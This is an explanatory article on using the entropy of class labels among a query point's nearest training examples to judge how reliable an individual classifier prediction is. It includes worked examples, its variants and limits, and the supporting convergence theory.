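# Label entropy among nearest neighbours as a measure of a classifier's uncertainty

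## What are a k-vicinity, label entropy and epistemic uncertainty?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a medical scan. It learns from training examples, which are past inputs paired with their correct class, called the label. Label entropy among nearest neighbours helps judge a single prediction by measuring how mixed the labels are among the training examples most similar to the new input. If the labels are split rather than nearly all the same, the training data don't clearly support one class for such inputs, and the prediction deserves less trust even if the classifier is accurate overall.

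### Average accuracy and the single prediction

*Reliability evaluation of individual predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the method and introduces it with a loan example. A data science company has built a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and it gives one applicant a poor chance. The company and the banker both know that the model is accurate on average, but the banker has to decide about one person, and wants to know whether this prediction is reliable and, if not, what evidence would justify setting it aside. In a mock-up of the banker's screen, a warning next to the prediction explains that the model has not seen enough examples similar to this applicant.

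Learning theory does not settle the banker's question, because its usual guarantee for a trained model *h* concerns average error. The guarantee has the form P(E(*h*) − E* > ε) ≤ δ, where E(*h*) is the model's expected loss, or average error over randomly drawn inputs, and E* is the lowest expected loss that any model of the same type can reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's expected loss is within ε of that minimum. A model that is right about every salaried applicant and wrong about every self-employed one is still 95 per cent accurate if 95 per cent of applicants draw a salary. Shahbazi and Asudeh construct a small example with two input features and a straight-line classifier whose test accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. One of their four hand-picked points lies far from the training data, and the classifier gets it wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric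 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same point with the example of a patient, who cares much more about the reliability of her own test result than about the test's average reliability.

Many classifiers attach a number to each prediction. A neural network usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Users tend to read the largest of these as the network's confidence, which can mislead them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83 per cent and the other "stone wall" with 88 per cent. Shahbazi and Asudeh found a similar fault in a much simpler probabilistic classifier, which gave a negligible probability to every class except the one on that side of the decision boundary, even in areas without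 training data.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its rate of correct answers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that it holds up far better in current image models than in older ones when test images differ from the training images. One current model, ConvNeXt, tends to be underconfident. But modern neural models still frequently give high confidence to wrong predictions, according to *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026). Calibration also describes predictions only on average. If 70 per cent of the predictions made with confidence 0.7 are correct, that does not identify the 30 per cent that are wrong, as *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out. Similarly, label entropy can mark a prediction as doubtful but cannot identify which doubtful predictions are wrong. Its advantage is that it uses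 evidence other than the model's own output.

A confidence of, say, 50 per cent for each of two classes is also hard to interpret. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) note in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that a network may produce it because its training data contained nothing similar and it is extrapolating, or because the input itself is ambiguous. Shahbazi and Asudeh build their method on nearly the same two cases. A new input, which they call a query point, may suffer from lack of support, meaning that the training data contain too few similar examples to ground a prediction, as with the loan applicant in the mock-up. It may also lie in an uncertain region, a part of the input space where nearby training examples carry different labels. Label entropy is used to detect uncertain regions. Lack of support is detected with outlier scores, which grow as a point lies farther from the training data or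 in a sparser area.

### Neighbours and the k-vicinity

To define "similar" and "nearby", we first turn every input into a list of numbers, called its representation. For a loan applicant, the list might hold monthly salary, loan amount and years in the present job. Each applicant becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the distance between two points measures how much the applicants differ. The most common choice is Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Salaries run into the thousands and years of employment do not, so raw salary differences would dominate the distance. Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore first rescale each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1. A feature without a natural order, such as type of housing, becomes a set of columns, one for each type, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others.

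Text and images have no such ready-made columns, so they are usually represented by an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from the input. Shahbazi and Asudeh concede that their scores can be no more accurate than the embeddings they use. Papernot and McDaniel take the vectors from inside the classifier they are examining. At each layer of the network, they compare the layer's output for a test input with its outputs for the training examples.

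Once a distance is defined, one can classify a point without training a model. The *k*-nearest-neighbour method finds the *k* training examples closest to the query point and predicts the class that most of them have. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) illustrates this with a case close to the banker's, in which the two features are monthly salary and an amount of money, and *k* is 3. In a common variant, each neighbour's vote is weighted by the inverse of its distance, so a neighbour twice as far away counts half as much. Label entropy uses the same neighbours only to check a prediction, which may come from any classifier, such as a neural network or a random forest.

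The *k*-vicinity of a query point is the smallest ball centred on it that contains its *k* nearest training examples (a circle, if there are two features). Its radius, the *k*-vicinity radius, is the distance from the query point to the *k*-th nearest training example. In a small example of Shahbazi and Asudeh's with ten training examples and *k* = 2, the query point (0.81, 0.76) has a *k*-vicinity radius of 0.286, the distance to its second-nearest training example. Their experiments use *k* = 10 by default.

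The ball grows until it contains *k* training examples, so it is small where they lie close together and large where they are sparse. Every query point therefore has a *k*-vicinity, even one that resembles nothing in the training data, though its nearest neighbours may be very far away.

### Entropy, and the entropy of labels

Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948 in his work on communication, measures how uncertain the outcome of a random event is when one knows the probabilities. Its building block is the surprise of a single outcome. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits: none at all if it was certain to happen, 1 bit if its probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

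H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time gives a surprise of 0.51 bits on heads and 1.74 bits on tails, which average to 0.88 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and the maximum rises with the number of outcomes; three equally likely ones give 1.58 bits. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat.)

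Label entropy applies this formula to the class proportions among the *k* nearest training examples. If seven of the ten past applicants most similar to the banker's repaid and three defaulted, the proportions are 0.7 and 0.3, and the label entropy is 0.88 bits, the same as for the biased coin. If all ten had repaid, it would be zero. The full computation involves a few more choices, but it never uses the classifier's output. Another common score does use it, by taking the entropy of the probabilities that the classifier predicts. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), presents entropy as a measure of the uncertainty in a model's predicted distribution. The two scores can differ, because a network can put 99 per cent on one class, and so have an output entropy close to zero, at a query point whose neighbours are evenly split.

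The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator is easier still to confuse with label entropy, since it too starts from the *k* nearest neighbours and ends in a Shannon entropy. But the entropy that it estimates belongs to the inputs: how widely the points spread over the space, whatever their class. If the inputs have the probability density *f*, the target is −∫ *f*(*x*) log *f*(*x*) d*x*. Çadırcı and Singull (2026), in *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy*, give the estimator as

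Ĥ = ψ(*N*) − ψ(*k*) + log *V* + (*d*/*N*) Σ log ρᵢ

where *N* is the number of points, *d* the number of dimensions, *V* the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions, ψ the digamma function (which for large numbers is close to the logarithm) and ρᵢ the distance from point *i* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. Large distances mean that the density around the points is low, which raises the estimate. Çadırcı and Singull use it to test whether data follow a normal distribution, a question in which classes play no part. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (2016) analyses its bias and variance.

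Shuffling the labels among the training examples changes the label entropy of most query points but leaves the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimate unchanged, because its formula contains no labels. Doubling every coordinate, of training examples and query points alike, doubles each ρᵢ and raises the estimate by *d* log 2, but every query point keeps the same neighbours and the same label entropy. Label entropy depends on distances only through the choice of neighbours. The estimator also yields one number for a whole data set, whereas label entropy has a value at each query point.

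Judging a prediction by its neighbours' labels is an older idea than this score. Papernot and McDaniel treated agreement among those labels as a sign of confidence, and counted the neighbours whose label differs from the prediction. They credit Caruana and colleagues with pioneering explanation by similar training examples. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in the preprint of *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, later presented their combined measures as "distrust" values that belong to a data set, regardless of the model trained on it. Other methods have since used label entropy. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (2026), for example, computes it among 10 and among 30 neighbours, as two of seven features that describe a point's surroundings.

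The score is an interpretability tool because a person can inspect the neighbours that produced it. The banker can look up the ten past applicants and see who they were and what happened to their loans. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) observes that inspecting the neighbours can also reveal a bad choice of features or distance. The banker might find, for instance, that the supposedly similar applicants have little in common with the current one. Noticing this takes some knowledge of the field. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cautions that explanations by example often assume knowledge that non-experts lack, and gives the example of recognising unfamiliar scripts, where users may be unable to check the output by eye.

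### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a coin will land heads or tails. This uncertainty is aleatoric because the process has a random component, and even a perfect model of it could only give probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about this as about the coin, but the uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary can supply.

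Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can occur together. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may estimate it at 20 per cent but be quite unsure of that figure for lack of data. The doubt about rain in the first case is mostly aleatoric, while the doubt about the figure in the second is mostly epistemic.

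A classifier's epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the best possible predictor, and the most obvious way to reduce it is to add training examples. Valdenegro-Toro describes a model trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would improve it. He contrasts this with measuring a table with a ruler, where repeated readings differ slightly and taking more of them doesn't make the next one less noisy. He also calls epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty". Hüllermeier and Waegeman use that term more narrowly, for doubt about whether one has chosen the right type of model, which they count as epistemic along with "approximation uncertainty", or doubt about how close the trained model comes to the best one of its type.

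The distinction affects what to do next. A bank that has rarely lent to fishermen can gather more records of their loans before it relies on the model's predictions about them. But it can't learn from any number of past loans whether a particular borrower will fall ill next year, so it can only price that risk or decline it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty may make no difference when someone has to decide immediately and can't learn more first.

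An entropy value alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A person who knows no Swahili and gives each meaning of *kichwa* a probability of one half has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for the fair coin. So although Papernot and McDaniel place their own neighbour-based method under epistemic uncertainty, we need a separate argument to decide whether the term also fits label entropy.

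The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap along a single feature. In the overlap the label is uncertain, and more examples described by that one feature will not change this. Adding a second feature separates the classes cleanly, so the uncertainty can be resolved, but the model is harder to fit and needs more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore the part that more training examples cannot remove when the features and classes are held fixed. A bank that starts to record its applicants' other debts has changed the problem, and some of what looked like chance in its old data may turn out to have been missing information.

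## How is the label entropy of a query point computed?

The computation needs labelled training examples, a distance and a value for *k*. The first two of its five steps happen once, before any query point arrives.

1. Scale the features. For each numerical feature, find the smallest and the largest value in the training data, and replace every value *v* by (*v* − min)/(max − min). Scale query points with the same two numbers, even if a query point then falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
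2. Build an index of the training examples, which is a data structure for finding nearby points without measuring the distance to every example.
3. Search the index for the *k* training examples closest to the query point.
4. Count how many of the *k* belong to each class, and divide each count by *k* to get the proportions *p*ᵢ.
5. Compute H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If no neighbour belongs to a class, that class's proportion *p* is zero, and zero has no logarithm. By convention, the class then adds nothing to the sum, because *p* log *p* approaches zero as *p* does. Zare, Zare and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generative Oversampling Using an Entropy-Guided Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, state this convention for their Local Entropy Score, which uses the same formula. They compute the score for training examples to find the patients in a medical data set who lie where classes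 overlap, and then generate more artificial examples of the rarer classes there.

Methods scale features differently. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data alone.

With two classes and *k* = 10, the score can take six values:

| Neighbours in the two classes | Label entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
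| 10 : 0 | 0 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 : 2 | 0.72 |
| 7 : 3 | 0.88 |
| 6 : 4 | 0.97 |
| 5 : 5 | 1 |

The steps between them are uneven. A single dissenting neighbour adds 0.47 bits, nearly half of the maximum, while going from 7 : 3 to an even split adds only 0.12. A bank that sends every applicant above 0.8 bits to a human reviewer has in effect decided to tolerate two dissenters in ten but not three. (Ten labels are also a small sample, so the score carries a sampling error.)

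The formula ignores which class is which, so seven repaid loans and three defaults give the same entropy as three repaid loans and seven defaults. If all ten neighbours are repaid loans and the classifier predicts a default, the entropy is zero even though the prediction contradicts every neighbour. It therefore makes sense to report the majority class along with the entropy. Papernot and McDaniel's count of neighbours whose label differs from the prediction would also detect the disagreement.

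### Four query points on a plane

A small example shows what the score registers. Twelve training examples lie on a horizontal line in the plane. Six belong to class A, at 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and six to class B, at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. With *k* = 4, four query points have these label entropies:

| Query point | Position | Four nearest training examples | *k*-vicinity radius | Label entropy (bits) |
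|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.3, 0) | A at 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | (1.1, 0) | A at 0.8, 1.0; B at 1.2, 1.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| c | (6, 0) | B at 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 |
| d | (1.1, 5) | A at 0.8, 1.0; B at 1.2, 1.4 | 5.01 | 1 |

Point a lies among examples of class A and point b lies halfway between the classes, and their scores are as expected. Points c and d are far from all the training data. Yet c has the same score as a, because its four nearest examples all belong to one class, B, even though the closest is 3.8 away. Point d has the same four neighbours as b, so it has the same score.

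The example leaves the coordinates unscaled because all twelve training examples have a vertical coordinate of 0, which would make the formula in step 1 divide by zero. The usual remedy, which *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* uses, is to delete any feature that never varies in the training data. Here, that would make d identical to b and remove the only sign that d is unusual.

Ties in distance can also change the result. A query point at (1.0, 0) has two candidates for its fourth neighbour, A at 0.6 and B at 1.4, both 0.4 away. Its label entropy is 0.81 bits with A and 1 bit with B. The choice may depend only on the order in which the index stores the examples.

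### More than two classes

With *C* classes, the maximum label entropy is log₂ *C* bits. Zare and colleagues do not rescale the entropy, so its maximum is 1.58 bits on their three-class Alzheimer's data. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* divides the entropy by log *C*, so the maximum is 1 for any number of classes and the base of the logarithm does not matter.

Dividing by log *C* assumes that there are at least as many neighbours as classes. Since *k* neighbours can belong to at most *k* classes, the entropy cannot exceed log min(*C*, *k*). With 100 classes and 10 neighbours, ten different labels give the maximum entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Dividing by log₂ 100 = 6.64 gives 0.5, and no query point can score higher. Dividing by log min(*C*, *k*) instead mostly fixes this, but the maximum is still slightly below 1 when the neighbours cannot split evenly among the classes. For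 two classes, Zare and colleagues use *k* = 7, where the closest possible split is 4 : 3 and the entropy is at most 0.985 bits.

Normalised scores are also hard to compare between data sets. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a handwritten digit are five 4s and five 9s. If the classifier only has to tell 4s from 9s, the normalised entropy is 1. If it has to recognise all ten digits, the same neighbours give 1/3.32, or 0.30, although the doubt between 4 and 9 is just as great. A threshold chosen for one task therefore does not carry over to the other.

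### Ranking the score among the training examples

Shahbazi and Asudeh also need a number between 0 and 1 because their combined scores treat it as P_u, the probability that the query point belongs to an uncertain region. According to their text, the entropy in bits is used directly when there are two classes, and the query point's entropy is compared with those of the training examples when there are more. Their pseudocode makes this comparison in every case, so the text and pseudocode can give different results for two classes.

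The comparison starts from a sorted list of the label entropies of all training examples. Let *r* be the share of values in the list that are not larger than the query point's. Then

P_u = Φ((*r* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The mean μ is 1 minus the share of training examples that one expects to find in uncertain regions, and σ expresses how unsure one is of that share. The defaults are μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, for an expected share of 10 per cent. To estimate the share from the data, Shahbazi and Asudeh sort the entropies from high to low and look for the point where they drop sharply, which in their experiments usually came at 10 to 15 per cent.

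In the preprint, Shahbazi and Asudeh justify the ranking on the grounds that people only deploy a model that is accurate on data like its training data. They conclude that the model should also do well on a query point whose neighbours' labels are no more mixed than those around most training examples.

In the example on the plane, eight of the twelve training examples have neighbours of a single class, two have a label entropy of 0.81 bits, and two have a label entropy of 1 bit. For query points a and c, *r* is 8/12 and P_u is 0.01. For b and d, *r* is 1 and P_u is Φ(1) = 0.84. A query point whose neighbours split 3 to 1 would have a raw entropy of 0.81 bits but a P_u of only 0.25.

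Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the highest P_u the defaults allow is 0.84, even for a query point with more mixed neighbours than any training example. A query point with unanimous neighbours can still get a value well above zero, because its entropy of zero ties with that of every training example whose neighbours are also unanimous, and ties count as "not larger". If 85 per cent of the training examples have unanimous neighbours, *r* is 0.85 and P_u is Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. On an easier data set, where 95 per cent do, P_u is 0.69. Adjusting μ to the data does not solve this. If the expected share of uncertain examples equals the share with mixed neighbours, *r* equals μ, and every query point with unanimous neighbours gets 0.5.

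Counting only strictly smaller values would give these points a P_u of practically zero. The pseudocode specifies only a binary search of the sorted list, which can return either end of a run of equal values. Two faithful implementations could therefore give 0.31 and 0 for the same query point.

Noisy data produce the opposite error. Suppose the labels are so mixed that half of the training examples have a higher entropy than a query point whose neighbours' labels split 7:3. The point's raw entropy is 0.88 bits, but *r* is 0.5 and P_u is about 0.00003. The ranked score measures how unusual the mixture is for this data set, so it is a good guide to reliability only if the model is accurate on most of the data.

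When the query point is itself a training example, an index that contains it will return it as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. One therefore asks for *k* + 1 neighbours and discards the example itself, so that its entropy is computed from *k* other examples, as it is for a new point. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* leaves each example out in this way, and so does a worked table in Shahbazi and Asudeh's preprint. Suppose that *k* = 4 and an example of class B lies in the middle of class A, perhaps because someone mislabelled it. Its four nearest neighbours all belong to class A, so the entropy is zero. If the example is counted as one of its own four neighbours, the split is 3 : 1 and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

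### Other measures of disagreement

Entropy is one of several ways to turn the class proportions into a score. Gini impurity, 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², is the probability that two labels drawn at random with replacement from the neighbours differ. The vote margin is the largest class proportion minus the second largest, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Shahbazi and Asudeh allow Gini impurity in place of entropy, and *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* uses both entropy and the vote margin.

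With two classes, all three put query points in the same order, and the choice affects only where to set a threshold. With more classes they can disagree:

| Split of ten neighbours | Label entropy (bits) | Gini impurity | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 : 2 : 2 | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 7 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The even split is the most uncertain of the three by vote margin but the least uncertain by entropy, because entropy gives a lot of weight to classes with a single neighbour. The margin seems the better guide if the user only wants to know whether the leading class might be wrong. Entropy is more useful when the number of remaining alternatives matters, as in a medical diagnosis where each possible disease requires its own test.

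For regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, Shahbazi and Asudeh replace entropy with the sum of the squared differences between the neighbours' values and their mean.

### Weighting the neighbours

Plain label entropy gives the *k*-th neighbour the same weight as the first. One can instead compute the proportions from the inverse-distance weights used in nearest-neighbour voting. In the example, the neighbours of a query point at (1.02, 0) split 2 : 2, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, but one of them, an A, is only 0.02 away. With inverse-distance weights, class A holds 87 per cent of the total weight and the entropy falls to 0.56 bits.

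These weights do not change the scores of the distant points c and d. All of c's neighbours belong to one class, so its score is the same under any weighting. For d, the weights are nearly equal and the two classes balance exactly.

Park and Koh (2022), in *Data Uncertainty without Prediction Models*, propose a weighted score that is meant to grow with distance from the data. They give each neighbour a weight of 1/*d*^α, where *d* is its distance from the query point. A small constant added to *d*^α prevents division by zero when a neighbour coincides with the query point. For each class *j*, they add up the weights of the neighbours that do not belong to *j* and divide this total by the sum of all the neighbours' weights, each raised to the power β. The score is the smallest result over all classes. It rises with distance if β is greater than 1, but at β = 1 scaling all distances by the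 same factor leaves it unchanged. With their usual settings of α = 1.5 and β = 1.2, doubling the distance of equally distant neighbours raises the score by about 23 per cent.

In the example, this score distinguishes d (about 0.81) from b (about 0.26), but it is zero for both a and c. If all neighbours belong to one class, the sum for that class is empty, so the score is zero at any distance. Park and Koh want uncertainty to be higher far from the data, but their formula achieves this only where the neighbours have different labels. They tested the score in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next. On census data, choosing by this score worked as well as choosing by the trained model's uncertainty, or slightly better. With a simple neural network for handwritten digits, it worked as well or slightly worse.

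Weights can also reflect how credible a neighbour's label is. *DW-KNN* (2025) describes a classifier that combines distance with a "validity" score adopted from earlier work. A training example's validity is the share of its own neighbours that have the same label. In label entropy, such weights would remove the effect of isolated labelling errors. If nine of ten neighbours belong to class A and the tenth is a lone B surrounded by As, the B has a validity of zero, and the entropy falls from 0.47 bits to zero. At point b the score would remain 1 bit, because the neighbours from the two classes are equally credible. However, a lone B may be a correct record of a rare case, and validity weights would give it no weight either.

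All these variants treat the neighbours one by one. In *Local Distribution in Neighborhood for Classification*, Mao, Hu and colleagues (2018) object that this loses information about how the neighbours are distributed, and they estimate that distribution to classify the query point. For example, the neighbours of point a lie on both sides of it, while those of point c all lie in the same direction, and neither label entropy nor a distance weight reflects this difference.

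### Predicted labels instead of true ones

The neighbours' labels can also come from the classifier itself. Karr, Bowen and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* for a program that assigns short pieces of DNA, called reads, to one of three viruses. Each read has 101 positions, and its neighbours are the 404 sequences that differ from it at exactly one position, not training examples. Some of them may never have been observed.

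Their score, Neighbor Similarity, is 1 minus the Hellinger distance between the read's own class and the distribution of classes that the program assigns to the neighbours. The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If *p* is the share of neighbours that get the same class as the read, the score simplifies to 1 − √(1 − √*p*). It is 1 if all neighbours share the read's class and 0 if none do. If one of the 404 neighbours gets a different class, the score falls to 0.96. The program put at least one neighbour in a different class for 65 per cent of the reads it classified wrongly and 23 per cent of those it classified correctly.

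The score carries information about errors and requires no access to the training data, but it measures how stable the classifier's decisions are, and a classifier can be stably wrong. Karr and colleagues found that far from the training data the program assigned nearly everything to one virus, an adenovirus, so agreement among neighbours there was not evidence that the labels were correct. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, repeat the warning that certainty is not correctness. When they corrupted about three quarters of the positions in the training reads, four types of classifier labelled almost every read as adenovirus. Label entropy is also zero at a distant point like c, but near the training data its labels come from observation, so it reveals a real mixture of classes even when the classifier misses it.

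Label entropy also requires no extra runs of the classifier, whereas Neighbor Similarity requires 404 for every read. Karr and colleagues found that they could estimate Neighbor Similarity from a random sample of 20 neighbours with an error of about 5 per cent, though they do not know whether this holds for larger problems.

### Search time and access to the data

Finding the neighbours takes almost all of the computing time for label entropy. Without an index, each query requires computing the distance to every training example. Ranking also requires the distances between training examples, about 530 million pairs for the 32,560 records of one census data set in Shahbazi and Asudeh's experiments.

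With a good index, the time per query grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and looking up the rank in a sorted list takes no longer. On a four-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, Shahbazi and Asudeh saw no meaningful change in query time as they increased the training set from 50 to 100,000 examples. Preparing the index and the sorted lists for 100,000 examples took less than a second.

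Those timing tests went up to only 20 features. One common index, the ball tree, groups the training examples into nested balls and skips any ball that is too far away to contain a near neighbour. As the number of features grows, it can skip fewer balls. According to an older edition of the documentation for scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, comparing the query with every example becomes more efficient above about 50 dimensions. Embeddings of text and images usually have hundreds of dimensions, and the text data set in Shahbazi and Asudeh's experiments has 20,958 features.

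Another drawback is that the training data must remain available. Scikit-learn's current guide, *Nearest Neighbors*, explains that nearest-neighbour classification simply stores the training examples, and computing label entropy requires those examples too. A company that sells a loan model to banks may not be free to hand over the loan records with it.

Shahbazi and Asudeh therefore train two regression models to estimate a query point's label entropy and its *k*-vicinity radius. They draw random points from the input space, compute the true values from each point's neighbours, and fit the models to these values. If the models' error on separate points exceeds a chosen limit, they double the number of points and try again. In theory the number of points needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, but far fewer sufficed in their tests, and the error of both models fell steadily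 as the sample grew. They drew some of the points uniformly and the rest from an approximation of the training data's distribution.

The estimates vary more smoothly than true label entropy, which jumps when a query point moves far enough to exchange one neighbour for another. A regression model may return 0.6 bits, for example, which no ten neighbours from two classes can produce. The banker also can no longer look up the ten past applicants behind the score.

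## Why does disagreement among neighbours mark an uncertain region?

The labels of the ten past applicants nearest to a new applicant are evidence about the probability that the new applicant will repay. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with the same recorded details as the new applicant would repay. A classifier given only those details can do no better than predict repayment for all of them, and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The bank does not know the true repayment rate and has probably never seen two applicants with identical details, so it looks at similar ones. If seven of the ten nearest repaid, the bank can roughly estimate that the new applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying and that the best prediction would be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

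In general terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. The class proportions among the neighbours estimate the class probabilities at the query point.
2. Label entropy, being the entropy of those proportions, therefore estimates the entropy of the class probabilities. This is the conditional entropy of the label at that input.
3. Where the conditional entropy is high, even the best possible classifier errs often.

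The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, always predicts the most likely class given the true class probabilities. Its error rate is called the Bayes error.

### From entropy to error

With two classes, the Bayes error at an input is the probability *e* of the less likely class. The conditional entropy there is −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*), which increases as *e* rises from 0 to one half, so each entropy corresponds to exactly one error rate. For example, 0.47 bits corresponds to an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.72 bits to 20 per cent, and 0.88 bits to 30 per cent.

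With more than two classes, the entropy H only confines the Bayes error *e* to a range. The most likely class has a probability of at least 2^(−H), so *e* is at most 1 − 2^(−H). Fano's inequality sets a lower limit on *e* by requiring H to be at most the two-class entropy of *e* plus *e* log₂(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of classes. With three classes, an entropy of 1 bit means that the best classifier errs between 23 and 50 per cent of the time.

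The first step needs more support, because the neighbours are different inputs from the query point. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, studied the simplest case, a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example. As the training data grow, that example moves closer and closer to the query point, until its label is in effect a second draw from the same probabilities. With two classes, the copied label is wrong if the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Where the best classifier errs 10 per cent of the time, copying errs 18 per cent of the time. Cover and Hart proved that with unlimited data the copying rule's overall error is at most twice the Bayes error. Two neighbours also disagree with each other with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so their disagreement is direct evidence of the error rate. (The same quantity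 is the Gini impurity of the class probabilities.)

### When the estimate converges

One neighbour gives only one sample of the label, and estimating a probability takes many. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that for any distribution of the data, estimates built from nearest neighbours can converge to the true class probabilities as the training data grow. Plain proportions among *k* neighbours converge in this way if *k* grows without limit while *k*/*n*, the share of the *n* training examples that count as neighbours, shrinks to zero (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 1994). Label entropy then converges too, because entropy is a continuous function of the proportions.

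The twelve examples on a line from the previous section show what each condition prevents. With *k* = 1, label entropy is zero at every query point because there is only one neighbour label. With *k* = 12, every query point has the whole training set as its neighbours, six from each class, so label entropy is 1 bit at all four points a, b, c and d.

Cover and Hart also needed to assume, roughly, that the class probabilities do not jump from one input to the next, as *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) recounts. Stone could drop this assumption because his result concerns the average over query points, and a few points with poor estimates have little effect on an average. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Pointwise Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Regression* treats the separate question of convergence at a single query point, without assuming anything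 about how the inputs are distributed.

Stone's theorem guarantees accuracy only in the limit of infinite training data. With a finite training set, the smoothness of the class probabilities determines how far the *k*-vicinity can extend before it includes examples with quite different probabilities. The theorem also covers only query points from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to a point like c, which lies far outside that data.

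### How rough the estimate is with ten neighbours

Suppose the *k*-vicinity is so small that all ten neighbours have exactly the query point's class probabilities. Their labels are then ten independent draws, and chance alone can push the score well away from the truth:

| Probability of the rarer class | Conditional entropy (bits) | Average label entropy, *k* = 10 (bits) | Chance that all ten agree | Chance of a score above 0.8 bits |
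|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 35% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 3% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 89% |

The average score is too low in every row. At a probability of 0.5, an even split of the ten labels scores the maximum of 1 bit, but it occurs only about a quarter of the time, and every other split scores less. At other probabilities, the average is too low because the entropy curve bends downwards, so a chance deviation in the proportions lowers the score more in one direction than an equal deviation raises it in the other.

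The Miller–Madow correction estimates this shortfall as (*C* − 1)/(2*k*) nats. For two classes and ten neighbours that is 0.05 nats, or 0.07 bits, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.92 and 1. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the order of the query points unchanged, so the correction matters only for reading the score as an error rate or comparing scores with different *k*. It is also too large when there are many classes. For 100 classes and ten neighbours it is 7.1 bits, more than the maximum entropy for 100 classes.

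The score's spread does more harm than its bias. If the rarer class has a probability of 10 per cent, all ten neighbours agree about a third of the time. The score is then 0, although even the best classifier is wrong for one such input in ten. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten unanimous neighbours rule out only probabilities above 26 per cent for the other class. A bank that sends every applicant with a score above 0.8 bits to a human reviewer would miss 38 per cent of those for whom the best classifier is wrong three times in ten. A high score is more informative, because the reviewer would see 89 per cent of the applicants whose two outcomes are equally likely, but only 7 per cent of those for whom the best classifier is wrong one time in ten.

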